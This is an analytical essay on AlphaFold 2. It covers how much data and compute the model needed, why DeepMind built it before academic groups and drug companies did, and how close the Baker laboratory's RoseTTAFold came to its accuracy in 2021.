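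couteiral argues from this dependence that AlphaFold 2 mostly learned the family history of proteins rather than their physics. But it also works well on proteins that people have designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary relatives. couteiral's explanation is that prediction involves both finding candidate shapes and judging which is best. The alignment helps mainly with the search, and designed proteins have such simple, regular folds that the search is easy. Jumper and colleagues suggest something similar, namely that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape but not to refine it. If so, AlphaFold 2 did learn some general rules about what proteins look like, though for most natural proteins it still needs relatives to know where to start.

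### How much data did it need?

The ablations don't show whether the design or the training data mattered more. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *OpenFold* with a rebuilt version of AlphaFold 2 that they could train themselves. It is a fair stand-in for the original. *OpenProteinSet*, the paper on OpenFold's training data, reports that on 90 domains from CASP15, OpenFold averaged a GDT_TS of 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

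The full training set contains about 132,000 different protein chains. Ahdritz and colleagues trained new models on random samples of between 1,000 and 17,000 chains, without self-distillation, and tested them on nearly 200 recently solved structures. They scored the models by lDDT, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on all the data peaked at 0.83. One trained on 10,000 chains, less than 8% of the data, passed 0.81 in about a third of the training steps, and one trained on 1,000 chains scored 0.64.

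Ahdritz and colleagues point out that 0.64 is higher than AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 at CASP13, which would mean that the new design did better with less than 1% of the data. The comparison favors OpenFold, because its test proteins were ordinary new PDB entries, which are easier on average than CASP targets, and AlphaFold 1 made its predictions blind. Still, AlphaFold 1 was trained on about 29,000 protein domains according to Senior and colleagues, or over 100,000 chains according to Ahdritz and colleagues. By either count, the new design needed far fewer examples to reach roughly the same accuracy.

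Random samples still contain a wide variety of shapes, so Ahdritz and colleagues ran a harder test in which they removed whole groups of shapes from the training data. They used a standard classification that sorts proteins into 42 broad architectures and 1,385 more specific topologies. The table gives the average lDDT on the same recent structures as before.

| Share of groups kept | Topologies | Architectures |
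|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

A model trained on half of the known topologies scored almost as well as one trained on all of them. With fewer than half, the variety of the training chains mattered more than their number. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

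Ahdritz and colleagues also trained one model almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both models scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain helices and sheets. The helix model did not form proper sheets in a protein made almost entirely of them, and it added a helix that should not be there, but it got some sheet regions of another protein into roughly the right shape. Each training set did include a few examples of the structure it was meant to exclude.

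These experiments suggest that the design mattered more than the number of known structures. AlphaFold 2's training data also support this. The structures in that data all date from before May 2018, so AlphaFold 2's advance over the systems at CASP13 that year did not come from newer structures.

But every OpenFold model, including the one trained on 1,000 chains, could still use alignments from the full sequence databases. The experiments reduced only the number of structures, so they do not show that AlphaFold 2 could have worked in the 1990s, when both the PDB and the sequence databases were small. The scores also do not reflect some weaknesses of the briefly trained models, which had not learned the rarer kinds of local structure. Ahdritz and colleagues say that, unlike the fully trained model, these models had not implicitly learned which shapes have low energy.

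### What did it cost to train?

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for neural networks. The main stage took about a week, and fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein took another four days. One training run therefore used about 34,000 core-hours (128 cores × 11 days × 24 hours). AlphaFold 2 required more than one run, because self-distillation uses predictions from a previously trained network and DeepMind used five sets of weights at CASP14.

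couteiral estimates the cost of a training run at about 50,000 hours on an A100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU), or $80,000 at Amazon's 2026 prices. This works out at $1.60 an hour. It is the price of repeating the work now, not what DeepMind paid in 2020. OpenFold's training also took about 50,000 GPU hours, so the estimate is realistic, although the two figures may not be independent.

Even this estimate excludes the cost of training a model to make the predictions for self-distillation. The OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2's published weights for that step, because training another full model first would have cost too much. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for that model as well, which could bring the total to about $160,000. A cheaper first model might be enough, since OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU hours, or 3% of the total, which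 would cost $2,400 at the same hourly price. Most of the later training refined details, such as removing overlaps between atoms.

AlQuraishi found that DeepMind had been largely economical with computation, though he had expected it to overcome difficult problems with sheer computing power. Training on short stretches of protein and calculating corrections only for the last recycling pass both saved a great deal of computation. The clearest exception was at CASP14, where the team ran the main part of the network several times on different random samples of the alignment and averaged the results. They later found that this made predictions eight times slower for almost no benefit. Without this averaging, one model predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on a single GPU.

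None of these figures include the experiments that led to the final design. Jumper and colleagues give the hardware and time for a training run, but not for the versions they tried and rejected, so the total could be many times larger. If the team had run the equivalent of 100 full training runs, the cost at 2026 prices would be $8 million. If it had stopped each of 100 trials after 3% of the training, which OpenFold's results suggest would often be enough to compare designs, the cost would be $240,000. The number of trials is hypothetical, and neither total includes salaries. The $80,000 is therefore a fair guide to the cost of retraining AlphaFold 2 from its published description, but not to the cost of developing it.

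## Why had no other group built it first?

By 2020 other groups had access to the same protein structures as DeepMind and had early versions of several of AlphaFold 2's main ideas, but none had put them together. The best-supported explanation is that DeepMind had a team that knew both machine learning and proteins, and could test far more ideas on this one problem than an academic laboratory could.

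Most of the evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the answer. John Jumper led the AlphaFold 2 team and shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. AlQuraishi and other academics were explaining their own defeat. DeepMind's 2018 result is a partial check on both sides' accounts, because the company already had plenty of money, computers and engineers, yet AlphaFold 1 was only moderately ahead. Those advantages alone can't explain AlphaFold 2, unless they took years to have their full effect.

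### What rivals already had

Two academic groups built end-to-end models before AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi released the recurrent geometric network (RGN), and John Ingraham and colleagues released NEMO a few months later. Like AlphaFold 2, both used the error in the final coordinates to train the whole network.

Neither RGN nor NEMO used coevolution. RGN worked from a profile, a table of how often each amino acid occurs at each position, and NEMO from either a profile or the protein's sequence alone. Suppose position 12 is positively charged in 70% of related proteins and negative in the rest, while position 47 is the reverse. The percentages in a profile would be the same whether or not the two positions changed together, so the evidence that they touch is lost.

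| System | Evolutionary input | How it reaches a structure | End to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGN | Profile | Builds the chain atom by atom, in one pass | Yes |
| NEMO | Profile or none | Simulates about 200 steps of folding | Yes |
| AlphaFold 1 | Statistics from the alignment | Minimises an energy in a separate program | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Full alignment | Moves separate residues into place in 8 steps, then repeats | Yes |

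RGN also had trouble with local detail. AlQuraishi says in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that CASP's automatic checks rejected all of its raw predictions because they contained impossible backbone angles. He repaired them with Rosetta, which made them somewhat less accurate. On one target the overall path of the chain looked good, but the model had a GDT_TS of only 34. He thought the lack of coevolution hurt RGN most, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he says that leaving it out may have been a strategic mistake.

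AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that account for a protein's orientation in space, but these needed so much computation that progress was slow, and DeepMind finished first. This near miss probably mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because a rival with that feature alone would still have been far behind. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper estimates that the feature was worth 2 or 2.5 of the roughly 30 GDT points that AlphaFold 2 gained over AlphaFold 1.

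Rivals were furthest from having the central part of AlphaFold 2, attention over alignments, although AlQuraishi wrote after CASP14 that simpler precedents existed. The best-known parallel, the MSA Transformer, came from researchers at Facebook and their academic partners in February 2021, three months after CASP14. Like AlphaFold 2, it learned by filling in hidden amino acids in an alignment. But its developers used it to predict contacts, and it had no way to produce a structure.

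DeepMind had started combining the parts of an end-to-end system much earlier. According to Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), the team fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into an early structure module in about October 2018. This system scored about 2 GDT points lower than AlphaFold 1, but it convinced the team that end-to-end prediction would work. When other groups learned how AlphaFold 1 worked that December, DeepMind already had a prototype of its replacement.

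### Data and computing power

Access to data is the easiest explanation to reject. DeepMind trained on the PDB, which was open to everyone, and Jumper says that AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 learned from exactly the same structures. For certain protein families, some drug companies had private collections at least as large as the PDB's, which gave them more data than DeepMind. DeepMind's BFD sequence database was also open to rivals.

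The available data may explain why DeepMind chose protein structure prediction. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024) lists three signs that a problem suits AI: an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction had all three, with CASP as the measure and the PDB as the data, but DeepMind's rivals had the same access to both.

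In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to startup founders, Jumper argues that his team's research was worth a hundredfold increase in data. He bases this on the OpenFold model that matched AlphaFold 1 with a small share of the PDB, but the hundredfold figure is shaky. In the 2026 interview, he describes 1% of the PDB as about 15,000 of 150,000 structures. That is 10%, which would make the research worth only a tenfold increase. OpenFold's smallest training set, with 1,000 chains, is about 1%, but that comparison favoured OpenFold.

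Computing power is a more plausible explanation. Jumper says a university could have afforded the final training run, and the estimate of $80,000 at 2026 prices supports him, though AlQuraishi thought in 2020 that the run used a lot of computing power by academic standards. Jumper says the real cost was in testing all the ideas that didn't work.

David Jones of University College London, a paid consultant on AlphaFold 1, also thinks universities lacked the computing power to run enough experiments. He told the journalist Marx, in *Episode 1, Predicting protein structure*, that academics could in theory have built AlphaFold 2, because it needed no new source of information. He had expected DeepMind to reveal a clever trick and was shocked that there wasn't one.

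Other projects had enormous computing power and did not solve the problem. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, cites Folding@home, which has linked volunteers' computers into a virtual supercomputer since 2000. Jumper had worked at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory with custom chips for simulating proteins. Both concentrated on how proteins move, so they are weak evidence of whether more computing power would have helped a group training neural networks.

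Tencent is a closer comparison because it is a large technology company, but its tFold server was far less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Belonging to a rich company was therefore not enough, although Tencent may have given the project only a small part of its resources. Outsiders can't tell how large DeepMind's advantage was without a figure for its failed experiments.

### Machine-learning skill

Few people who predicted protein structures knew deep learning well. couteiral recalls that almost nobody in structural biology used it before 2018, and that Baker's laboratory published its first real deep-learning paper, on trRosetta, only in 2019. Jones had used neural networks since his PhD, but he found DeepMind's methods well ahead of anything in his field. DeepMind's ideas about protein structure were out of date, however, and Jones says he told the team about the recent work on coevolution.

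Attention was also very new. Google researchers published the paper that made it famous in 2017, and Jones says nobody, including DeepMind, was using such models in 2016. Interest in them grew quickly between CASP13 and CASP14. Jones makes this point partly to defend academics, who had not spent years ignoring a known solution. The timing also helps explain why DeepMind advanced so much further in 2020 than in 2018, though its money and organisation were much the same in both years.

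Jumper says that replacing the older convolutional networks with a standard transformer, a published design built around attention, gives about the same accuracy. The improvement came from adapting attention to proteins, often by trial and error. At one point the team's network mixed attention with convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring cells of a grid. Someone deleted the convolutional layers without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate.

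The leading academic groups spent the same two years improving the previous design. According to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, Baker's and Zhang's groups at CASP14 still used a network to predict an energy function, as AlphaFold 1 had, and then used their own folding programs to search for its minimum. AlQuraishi says this two-stage approach was so entrenched that much of the criticism of RGN was that it lacked a search.

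DeepMind had to give up a successful system too. Jumper says that after AlphaFold 1 the team chose to work for a while without evolutionary information so that they could learn how to build physics into the network. This forced them to abandon programs they had tuned for years. When they returned to evolutionary data with a new design, it was almost immediately better than their earlier work. RGN and NEMO had also started without evolutionary information, but AlQuraishi and Ingraham's group had not added it by CASP14.

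### "Fast and focused" research

AlQuraishi thinks the main reason, apart from the people themselves, was how DeepMind organises research, which he calls "fast and focused". Its scientists have few administrative duties and stay in the same job for years, and each has mastered at least one discipline. An academic laboratory constantly loses experienced students and postdocs, because its main purpose is to train them.

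Academics also need individual reputations to get jobs and grants, so spending years on a small part of someone else's project hurts their careers. DeepMind's CASP14 abstract, by contrast, named 18 people as joint first authors. AlQuraishi takes this as a sign that everyone was working towards the same result, with more coordination than universities can achieve.

Jones likewise contrasts a typical academic project, which has one postdoc and the resources of one grant, with DeepMind, which could work on every part of the problem at once. He also praises DeepMind's research engineers, who build and scale up the software and whom the company treated as equal members of the team. AlQuraishi wrote in 2018 that academic laboratories had almost no well-paid engineers of this kind. He guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from sophisticated engineering of its network.

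A group with the same skill and data as DeepMind could still have arrived years later if it tested ideas more slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Jumper says that even very successful machine-learning researchers find that nine out of ten ideas fail. He also says that AlphaFold 2 came from many medium-sized gains, which he compares to 18 doubles in baseball instead of one or two home runs. Taken literally, 18 useful ideas would require about 180 trials. The testing rates here are invented, but a team that tests two ideas a week would need 90 weeks, a little less than the time between two CASP rounds. A postdoc who tests one every two weeks would need almost seven years.

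The claim about stable teams is harder to support. Jumper's Nobel slides list 19 people for AlphaFold 1 and 34 for AlphaFold 2, with only 11 names on both lists. Eight of the original 19, or 42%, were no longer credited one CASP round later. By comparison, an academic laboratory whose members each stay five years would lose about 40% of them in two years. Author lists are a crude measure of turnover, and one of the eight was Jones, an outside consultant. Jumper and several other central researchers stayed. DeepMind's advantage seems to have come more from keeping a core group and adding many people to it than from low turnover.

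Academic incentives may also have discouraged other groups from pursuing an approach that at first gave worse results, as DeepMind did. Its first end-to-end prototype was worse than its existing system, and Jones recalls Hassabis saying that the team's results got worse for quite a long time before they improved. A postdoc on a two-year contract would have struggled to continue through such a period. AlQuraishi complains that journals and funders in biology reward the best score over new ideas. RGN is a counterexample, because he published it despite its low scores, but publishing an unusual idea once is easier than keeping twenty people working on it while the scores fall.

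AlQuraishi thinks DeepMind's way of working suits problems with a clear goal, but he does not want all of biology to adopt it, because much of biology consists of finding the right question. He also argues that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would probably have published AlphaFold 2's ideas along the way, together with others that DeepMind never thought of. Once someone has solved a problem, it is hard to publish a second solution. He still says he would not give up AlphaFold 2 in exchange for those other ideas.

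### Did CASP's two-year cycle slow everyone down?

AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that a few hundred researchers in dozens of academic groups were working on structure prediction. About ten people at DeepMind had just beaten all of them. He blamed much of the academic groups' defeat on secrecy. Each group wanted to win the next CASP, so it kept its best ideas secret until the results came out, and other groups wasted time rediscovering them. Machine learning researchers usually share results every few months, and DeepMind's team could share theirs internally all the time.

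couteiral's main example is that nobody combined Xu's and Zhang's methods before CASP13. Xu posted his method for predicting distances only a few weeks before the CASP13 results became public, too late for anyone else to use it in that round. couteiral also blames CASP's two-year cycle for slow progress before AlphaFold.

CASP had good reason to be cautious, since early predictors had sometimes known the answers in advance. AlQuraishi argued that most researchers had since learned to separate training data from test data properly. He had built ProteinNet, a standard dataset for comparing methods between CASP rounds, and he wanted groups to publish more often and release their code. He still wanted to keep CASP, and thought DeepMind's results would have been much less convincing without it.

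Janet Thornton, a former director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, described the field differently, telling Marx that groups at CASP usually scored close together because they read each other's papers and knew what was going on. RGN, NEMO and trRosetta also came out between CASP rounds. DeepMind was at least as secretive as its rivals. According to couteiral, when Jumper interviewed for a job there, nobody would admit that the group worked on protein structure.

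The CASP14 results suggest that the two-year cycle explains more about the slow progress before 2018 than about the gap in 2020. After CASP13, DeepMind gave two talks and answered questions freely, and AlQuraishi says many groups could reproduce its results right away. Those groups had almost two years to build on AlphaFold 1, and they overtook it but still finished far behind AlphaFold 2. Better sharing might well have produced AlphaFold 1 sooner, but knowing how it worked did not lead any other group to AlphaFold 2's method.

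### Why did drug companies stay out?

AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies than about academics. Drug companies employ hundreds of thousands of people and depend on knowing protein structures, yet a company with almost no background in molecular science had beaten them. He compared this to a drug company suddenly winning the main image recognition contest while technology companies had done no research on the subject. He thought that scenario absurd, because technology companies fund basic research, whereas drug companies had cut theirs to concentrate on particular drugs.

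He saw this as a failure to attract people as much as a failure to spend money. He wrote that ambitious machine-learning researchers avoided drug companies because the companies had no serious basic research for them to join. He made an exception for some newer firms such as Atomwise.

Drug companies had a commercial reason to stay out, which AlQuraishi partly accepted in 2020. Most of the cost of a new drug comes long after researchers have chosen a protein to target, so even getting structures quickly and routinely would not change the business much. Drug designers also often need accuracy better than 1 Å, and they need to see the protein with a drug molecule attached. AlphaFold 2 could not provide that. AlQuraishi argued that drug companies should have worked on the problem anyway, to build a research programme that the best scientists would want to join.

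DeepMind did not need a product. Thornton remembers that its researchers visited her institute while Jones was a consultant and asked only what biologists would do with the structures if DeepMind could predict them. Kahn reports that the company lost £470 million in 2018 and that its parent company covered the losses. Few drug companies would have paid for years of work that lost money and did not have to lead to a product.

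AlQuraishi bases his criticism of drug companies on what he learned from his contacts in the industry, and he admits that a company could have had a secret system. He gives no figures for what the companies spent. If he is right that they barely tried, that helps explain why DeepMind had so few well-funded competitors, but we still don't know whether a drug company would have succeeded.

### The people and their luck

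AlQuraishi thinks the most important reason was who was on the team. He argues that even at DeepMind, a different group would probably have had a different result.

According to Kahn, Hassabis decided to take on protein folding in 2016, soon after AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. About half a dozen generalists started the project. They first tried the approach that had worked for Go, in which a program improves by playing against itself, but it didn't work well, partly because protein folding has no opponent. They switched to learning from known structures, and the team eventually grew to about 20.

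DeepMind also wanted at least one real expert on proteins, and hired Jumper. He had trained in physics and worked on protein simulations at D. E. Shaw Research, then moved into machine learning during his PhD because he no longer had access to the laboratory's special computers. Andrew Senior had led the work on AlphaFold 1, and Jumper led AlphaFold 2. The second system was a much larger advance from the same company, which fits AlQuraishi's view. But the attention mechanism had also become available by then, and the team had two more years of experience, so the comparison can't isolate Jumper's contribution.

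Jumper credits AlphaFold 2's success mostly to the number of ideas in it. On one of his Nobel slides, he asks which parts of the system mattered and answers "All of it". A reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper told the team that it contained enough ideas for six or seven papers. Experience with one problem helped the team produce these ideas. Jumper says years of failed attempts gave them a feel for which changes would help on proteins.

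Luck played some part, most clearly in the timing, since attention became popular just as DeepMind was looking for a new design. The decision to work without evolutionary data could also have been a waste of time.

If AlphaFold 2 depended on many separate gains, luck mattered less to the outcome. If one idea in ten works, finding 18 useful ideas takes an average of 180 trials, with a standard deviation of about 40, so luck would usually lengthen or shorten the work by about a fifth. If success had instead depended on a single idea with a 1 in 180 chance, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be about 180, and a much slower rival could easily have got there first. The calculation assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently, which is only roughly true, since some parts of AlphaFold 2 could replace others.

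### When would others have arrived?

The available estimates run from about 2025 to 2030, and the later ones are mostly guesswork.

| Basis of the estimate | Likely arrival without AlphaFold 2 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Other groups' GDT_TS trend | 2025 or 2026 | They keep gaining about 5 points a year |
| AlQuraishi's expectation in 2018 | Late 2020s | His memory of a forecast he never wrote down |
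| Jones's guess | About 2030 | University computers become fast enough |

The trend is the only estimate based on measured scores, but the date it gives could be too early, because it includes the help rivals got from AlphaFold 1 and doesn't account for the practical limit of GDT_TS. AlQuraishi's expectation has a similar problem, since he formed it after DeepMind had joined the field and sped it up.

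Jones told Marx that academics would probably have reached a similar solution, perhaps by a slightly different route, but that it would have taken ten years. He reasoned that the same machine-learning methods would have spread anyway, and that universities would eventually have had computers fast enough to test them. He called the prediction just a guess and added that academics might never have reached a solution.

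Whether ten years is reasonable depends on how short of computing power the universities were. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls to a sixteenth in ten years, so Jones would be right if academics could afford a sixteenth of the experiments they needed. If they could afford a quarter, the wait would be five years. Neither Jones nor DeepMind gives a figure for this shortfall.

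Jones was also thinking only of universities. Another technology company might have built such a system sooner than they would. The MSA Transformer is some evidence for this, because it came out so soon after CASP14 that its developers had probably begun work before DeepMind's announcement. Protein researchers would therefore likely have been using attention over alignments by 2021 even without DeepMind. Another company would still have had to connect it to a structure module and make the whole system work, which took DeepMind many experiments.

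The first academic system to come close, RoseTTAFold, appeared in mid-2021, but that date does not show when academics would have succeeded on their own. Baker told the BBVA Foundation that his group began meeting every week to try out ideas after Jumper had outlined some of the concepts behind AlphaFold 2.

Later systems can't show whether another group could have built AlphaFold 2 independently, because every group working after CASP14 had heard at least an outline of its design. The explanations for DeepMind's lead are just as hard to separate. DeepMind had computing power, engineers, machine-learning experts and a coordinated team, and no known rival had all but one of these, so no comparison shows how much each mattered. Before other groups knew any details of the design, AlphaFold 2 had also shown them that a solution was possible. AlQuraishi points out that nobody knew this until November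 2020.

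## How close did RoseTTAFold come before AlphaFold 2's code was public?

RoseTTAFold was clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2. David Baker's laboratory built it in six and a half months, after hearing DeepMind's talk at CASP14 but without a paper or code from DeepMind to follow. Later tests by other groups suggest that RoseTTAFold closed about 40% of the gap between the laboratory's own automatic server and AlphaFold 2, and a smaller share of the gap between stronger CASP14 entries and AlphaFold 2.

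### What DeepMind revealed in December 2020

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 on 1 December 2020 in a talk of about half an hour. The results had already shown other groups that this level of accuracy was possible. The talk added an outline of the method. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five points they took from it:

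- The network starts from the alignment itself instead of statistics calculated from it.
- It uses attention in place of convolution.
- It has one track for the sequences and another for the distances between residues, and it passes information back and forth between them.
- It then refines the atoms' coordinates in three dimensions, with a network that takes rotation into account.
- Training is end to end.

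AlQuraishi's list in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* is similar but also includes templates. He had to guess many details from the slides. He thought the network made a few hundred rounds of updates to the distances and about ten to the coordinates, which was close to the real numbers of 192 and eight. But he could not tell how the network got from distances to a first set of coordinates. Neither list includes the triangle updates, the FAPE error measure or training on the network's own predictions.

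AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". DeepMind had been much more open two years earlier, and he warned that it could lose the field's goodwill by withholding details. He hoped a preprint would soon provide them.

Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story, reports that DeepMind promised a full paper and access to the software but said little else. Baker recalled "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics, who did not know how to keep working on a problem that someone else had solved without explaining how. Minkyung Baek, a computational chemist in his laboratory, felt as if she had lost her job, but the talk also gave her ideas she was eager to try.

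### How RoseTTAFold works

Baek and her colleagues first built a network with two tracks, as DeepMind had described. It was considerably more accurate than trRosetta, the system behind the laboratory's CASP14 entries. They then added a third track, which holds the coordinates of the protein's backbone. All three tracks use attention, and each passes information to the others throughout the network.

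Suppose the alignment gives only weak evidence about residues 12 and 47, and the distance track rates 6 Å and 14 Å about equally likely. The coordinate track may already have used other, more certain distances to fold the chain so that the two residues lie 7 Å apart. The distance track can then give 6 Å more weight, and the sequence track can reprocess the alignment for signs that the residues evolved together. The coordinate track then uses the improved evidence to adjust the fold.

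AlphaFold 2 builds coordinates only after it has processed the alignment and the distances, which Baek and colleagues present as the main difference between it and RoseTTAFold. The difference is smaller than they thought, because AlphaFold 2 feeds its finished structure back through the network. Its coordinates can therefore affect how it processes the alignment, but only on the next pass.

The third track made the network larger, and the laboratory's hardware lacked the memory to train it on whole large proteins. The team instead trained it on two separate stretches of a chain at a time, totaling 260 residues. A table of residue pairs grows with the square of the length, so 260 residues need 67,600 cells and 520 would need four times as many. To predict a long protein, the program runs the network on many such pairs of stretches and averages the results.

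Combining several partial predictions gave more accurate structures than predicting the whole protein at once. The team explained this by saying that the program can choose the most relevant related sequences for each part of the protein. RoseTTAFold could use only the top 1,000 sequences, while some alignments contain more than 10,000.

RoseTTAFold can produce the final structure in two ways. An end-to-end version predicts the backbone coordinates directly. The other version passes predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, a folding program that also adds the side chains. The PyRosetta version was more accurate, so the best version of RoseTTAFold still used the two-stage approach of AlphaFold 1 and trRosetta. The team blamed the weaker end-to-end results on limited memory and the missing side chains, and expected that version to catch up eventually.

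### How much of the gap did it close?

Baek and colleagues report that RoseTTAFold clearly outperformed the two best automatic servers on the CASP14 targets, as well as their own laboratory's human entry, which had come second to AlphaFold 2. They also say it was "still not as good as AlphaFold2". They show the scores as a bar chart, but other groups have since run RoseTTAFold on the same targets and published numerical scores.

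RoseTTAFold's average TM-score was about 0.14 below AlphaFold 2's. *Improving protein structure prediction using templates and sequence embedding*, a paper on a rival method, reports an average of 0.744 for the PyRosetta version of RoseTTAFold on 91 targets. *LightRoseTTA*, a paper on a smaller network, gives RoseTTAFold 0.751. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (Wuyun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.887 for AlphaFold 2 on 91 domains, using the version that DeepMind later released.

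The share of the original gap that it closed is

share = (RoseTTAFold − starting point) / (AlphaFold 2 − starting point)

The result depends heavily on the starting point. *FALCON2*, a paper on another prediction server, reports the two automatic servers' scores on 91 domains. The score for Baker's human entry comes from *Protein Structure Prediction*, which covers only 87 targets and reports an average of 0.91 for AlphaFold 2 on them.

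| Starting point at CASP14 | TM-score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's automatic server | 0.655 | 38 to 41% |
| Zhang's automatic server | 0.706 | 21 to 25% |
| Baker's human entry | 0.74 | 2 to 6% |

The first row is the best measure of how much the new network improved on the old one, because the same laboratory built both and neither had human help. The last row is closest to the widely reported 2020 gap between AlphaFold 2 and the runner-up.

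The last row also conflicts with the team's report that RoseTTAFold clearly beat the human entry. One possible reason is that the first retest appears in a comparison of predictions made without templates, which the human entry used, so the retests may underestimate RoseTTAFold. But RoseTTAFold would have needed a score of about 0.825, far above either retest, to close half the gap between the human entry and AlphaFold 2.

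The remaining gap is easier to judge in GDT_TS. *LightRoseTTA* reports an average of 70.1 for RoseTTAFold, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 88.0 at CASP14. As a rough guide, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* says that a model scoring 70 has the overall fold right, and one scoring 90 also has the atomic details right, including side chains.

Some of the press coverage went much further than the paper. Starkville Daily News' *Researchers match DeepMind's AlphaFold2 protein folding power with faster, freely available model* opens by saying that researchers claim to have "leapfrogged" DeepMind. The university's press release, UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, is more careful, but still says the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. AlQuraishi's judgement at the time was closer to the evidence. He called the gains impressive but "not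 quite yet at AlphaFold2 level" in a tweet copied by Jim1348 (2021), a user of the Baker laboratory's message board.

### The answers were already known

AlphaFold 2 predicted the CASP14 structures before they were public, and RoseTTAFold predicted them afterwards. This gave Baek and her colleagues an advantage even if they kept the targets out of the training data. They tried many designs and compared several on the CASP14 targets. If they also used those scores to choose the final design, some of its lead over the other designs could have been luck.

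If a team tests 20 equally good designs, and chance moves each one's average score up or down by about 0.01, the top scorer will typically look almost 0.02 better than it is. These numbers are invented, but an error of that size would matter for the small differences between RoseTTAFold and the human entry. It would not affect the conclusion that AlphaFold 2 was more accurate, because RoseTTAFold fell well short even with this advantage.

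The team did have a blind test in CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation), which sends servers new sequences every week, shortly before the PDB releases the matching structures. Testing of RoseTTAFold began on 15 May 2021. Baek and colleagues' preprint reports results for 28 targets of medium or high difficulty, and the published paper reports results for 69, through 19 June. RoseTTAFold beat every other server in the test, including the laboratory's older server, Robetta.

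The CAMEO results show that RoseTTAFold improved on earlier public methods, but they can't show how close it came to AlphaFold 2, which was not among those servers.

RoseTTAFold also helped to solve structures that nobody had yet determined, so knowing the answers could not have influenced its predictions. The team took four sets of X-ray data that crystallographers had been unable to interpret using known structures. They obtained the missing phases for all four with RoseTTAFold's models, but for none with trRosetta's. For one part of a bacterial surface protein, 95 residues of the RoseTTAFold model matched the final structure to within 3 Å, compared with 54 residues of the closest known relative.

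These successes resemble what AlphaFold 2 did for the receptor T1100 at CASP14, and they show that a predictor could help experimenters without equaling AlphaFold 2. But four proteins are too few to estimate how often RoseTTAFold would succeed, while Pereira and colleagues had tested AlphaFold 2's models on 32 targets.

The team also modelled 693 domains from human proteins, many of them linked to disease. RoseTTAFold gave more than a third of these models a confidence score above 0.8. In the preprint, the team equated that level of confidence with an average error of 1.5 Å, based on a test set of known structures. In the published paper, it used the CASP14 targets instead, and the figure rose to 2.6 Å. Even the confident models were therefore probably less accurate than readers of the preprint would have thought.

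### Predicting protein complexes

RoseTTAFold could also predict how several proteins fit together, which AlphaFold 2 had not done at CASP14. The usual method was to model each protein separately and then search for the best way to fit them together. This works poorly if the proteins change shape when they bind. RoseTTAFold takes two or more sequences at once and predicts the backbones of all the chains together, so each chain can affect the predicted shape of the others.

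The team had not trained RoseTTAFold to predict protein complexes. Its training examples were single proteins, but each consisted of two stretches with a gap between them, so it could treat two separate proteins in much the same way. It probably relied mainly on coevolution between the partners. Its predictions were more accurate when the team could find more paired sequences, which fits this explanation.

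Many of RoseTTAFold's models of known two- and three-chain complexes from the bacterium *E. coli* had a TM-score above 0.8. RoseTTAFold also modelled a human immune signal, interleukin-12, bound to its receptor, and this four-chain model fitted an existing cryo-EM map well. These results show that the approach could work. They do not establish how often a biologist could rely on it, because "many" is not a success rate and the laboratory did not test the predictions blind.

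### Hardware and speed

The press release says that RoseTTAFold can compute a structure in ten minutes. That is how long the end-to-end version takes to produce a backbone for a protein of fewer than 400 residues on an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card. The ten minutes exclude the search for related sequences and templates, which takes about an hour and a half. The more accurate version needs the same search, then five minutes on the same card and an hour on 15 ordinary processor cores, a little over two and a half hours in total.

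These times still compared very well with those DeepMind had reported for some CASP14 predictions, which took days on several GPUs. But according to Portside, the version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind released in July was about 16 times faster than the one it had used at CASP14, which made it similar in speed to RoseTTAFold.

The laboratory ran RoseTTAFold on a public server, so most biologists did not need the hardware themselves. In roughly its first month, the server predicted the structures of more than 5,000 proteins for about 500 people. During that month, RoseTTAFold was probably the most accurate predictor freely available to scientists outside DeepMind.

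### Why was it less accurate?

Baek and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Limited hardware kept their networks small, DeepMind may have used a better design or measure of error, and DeepMind used far more computing power for each prediction. The last now looks unlikely, because DeepMind later found that most of the extra computing at CASP14 had added almost nothing to accuracy.

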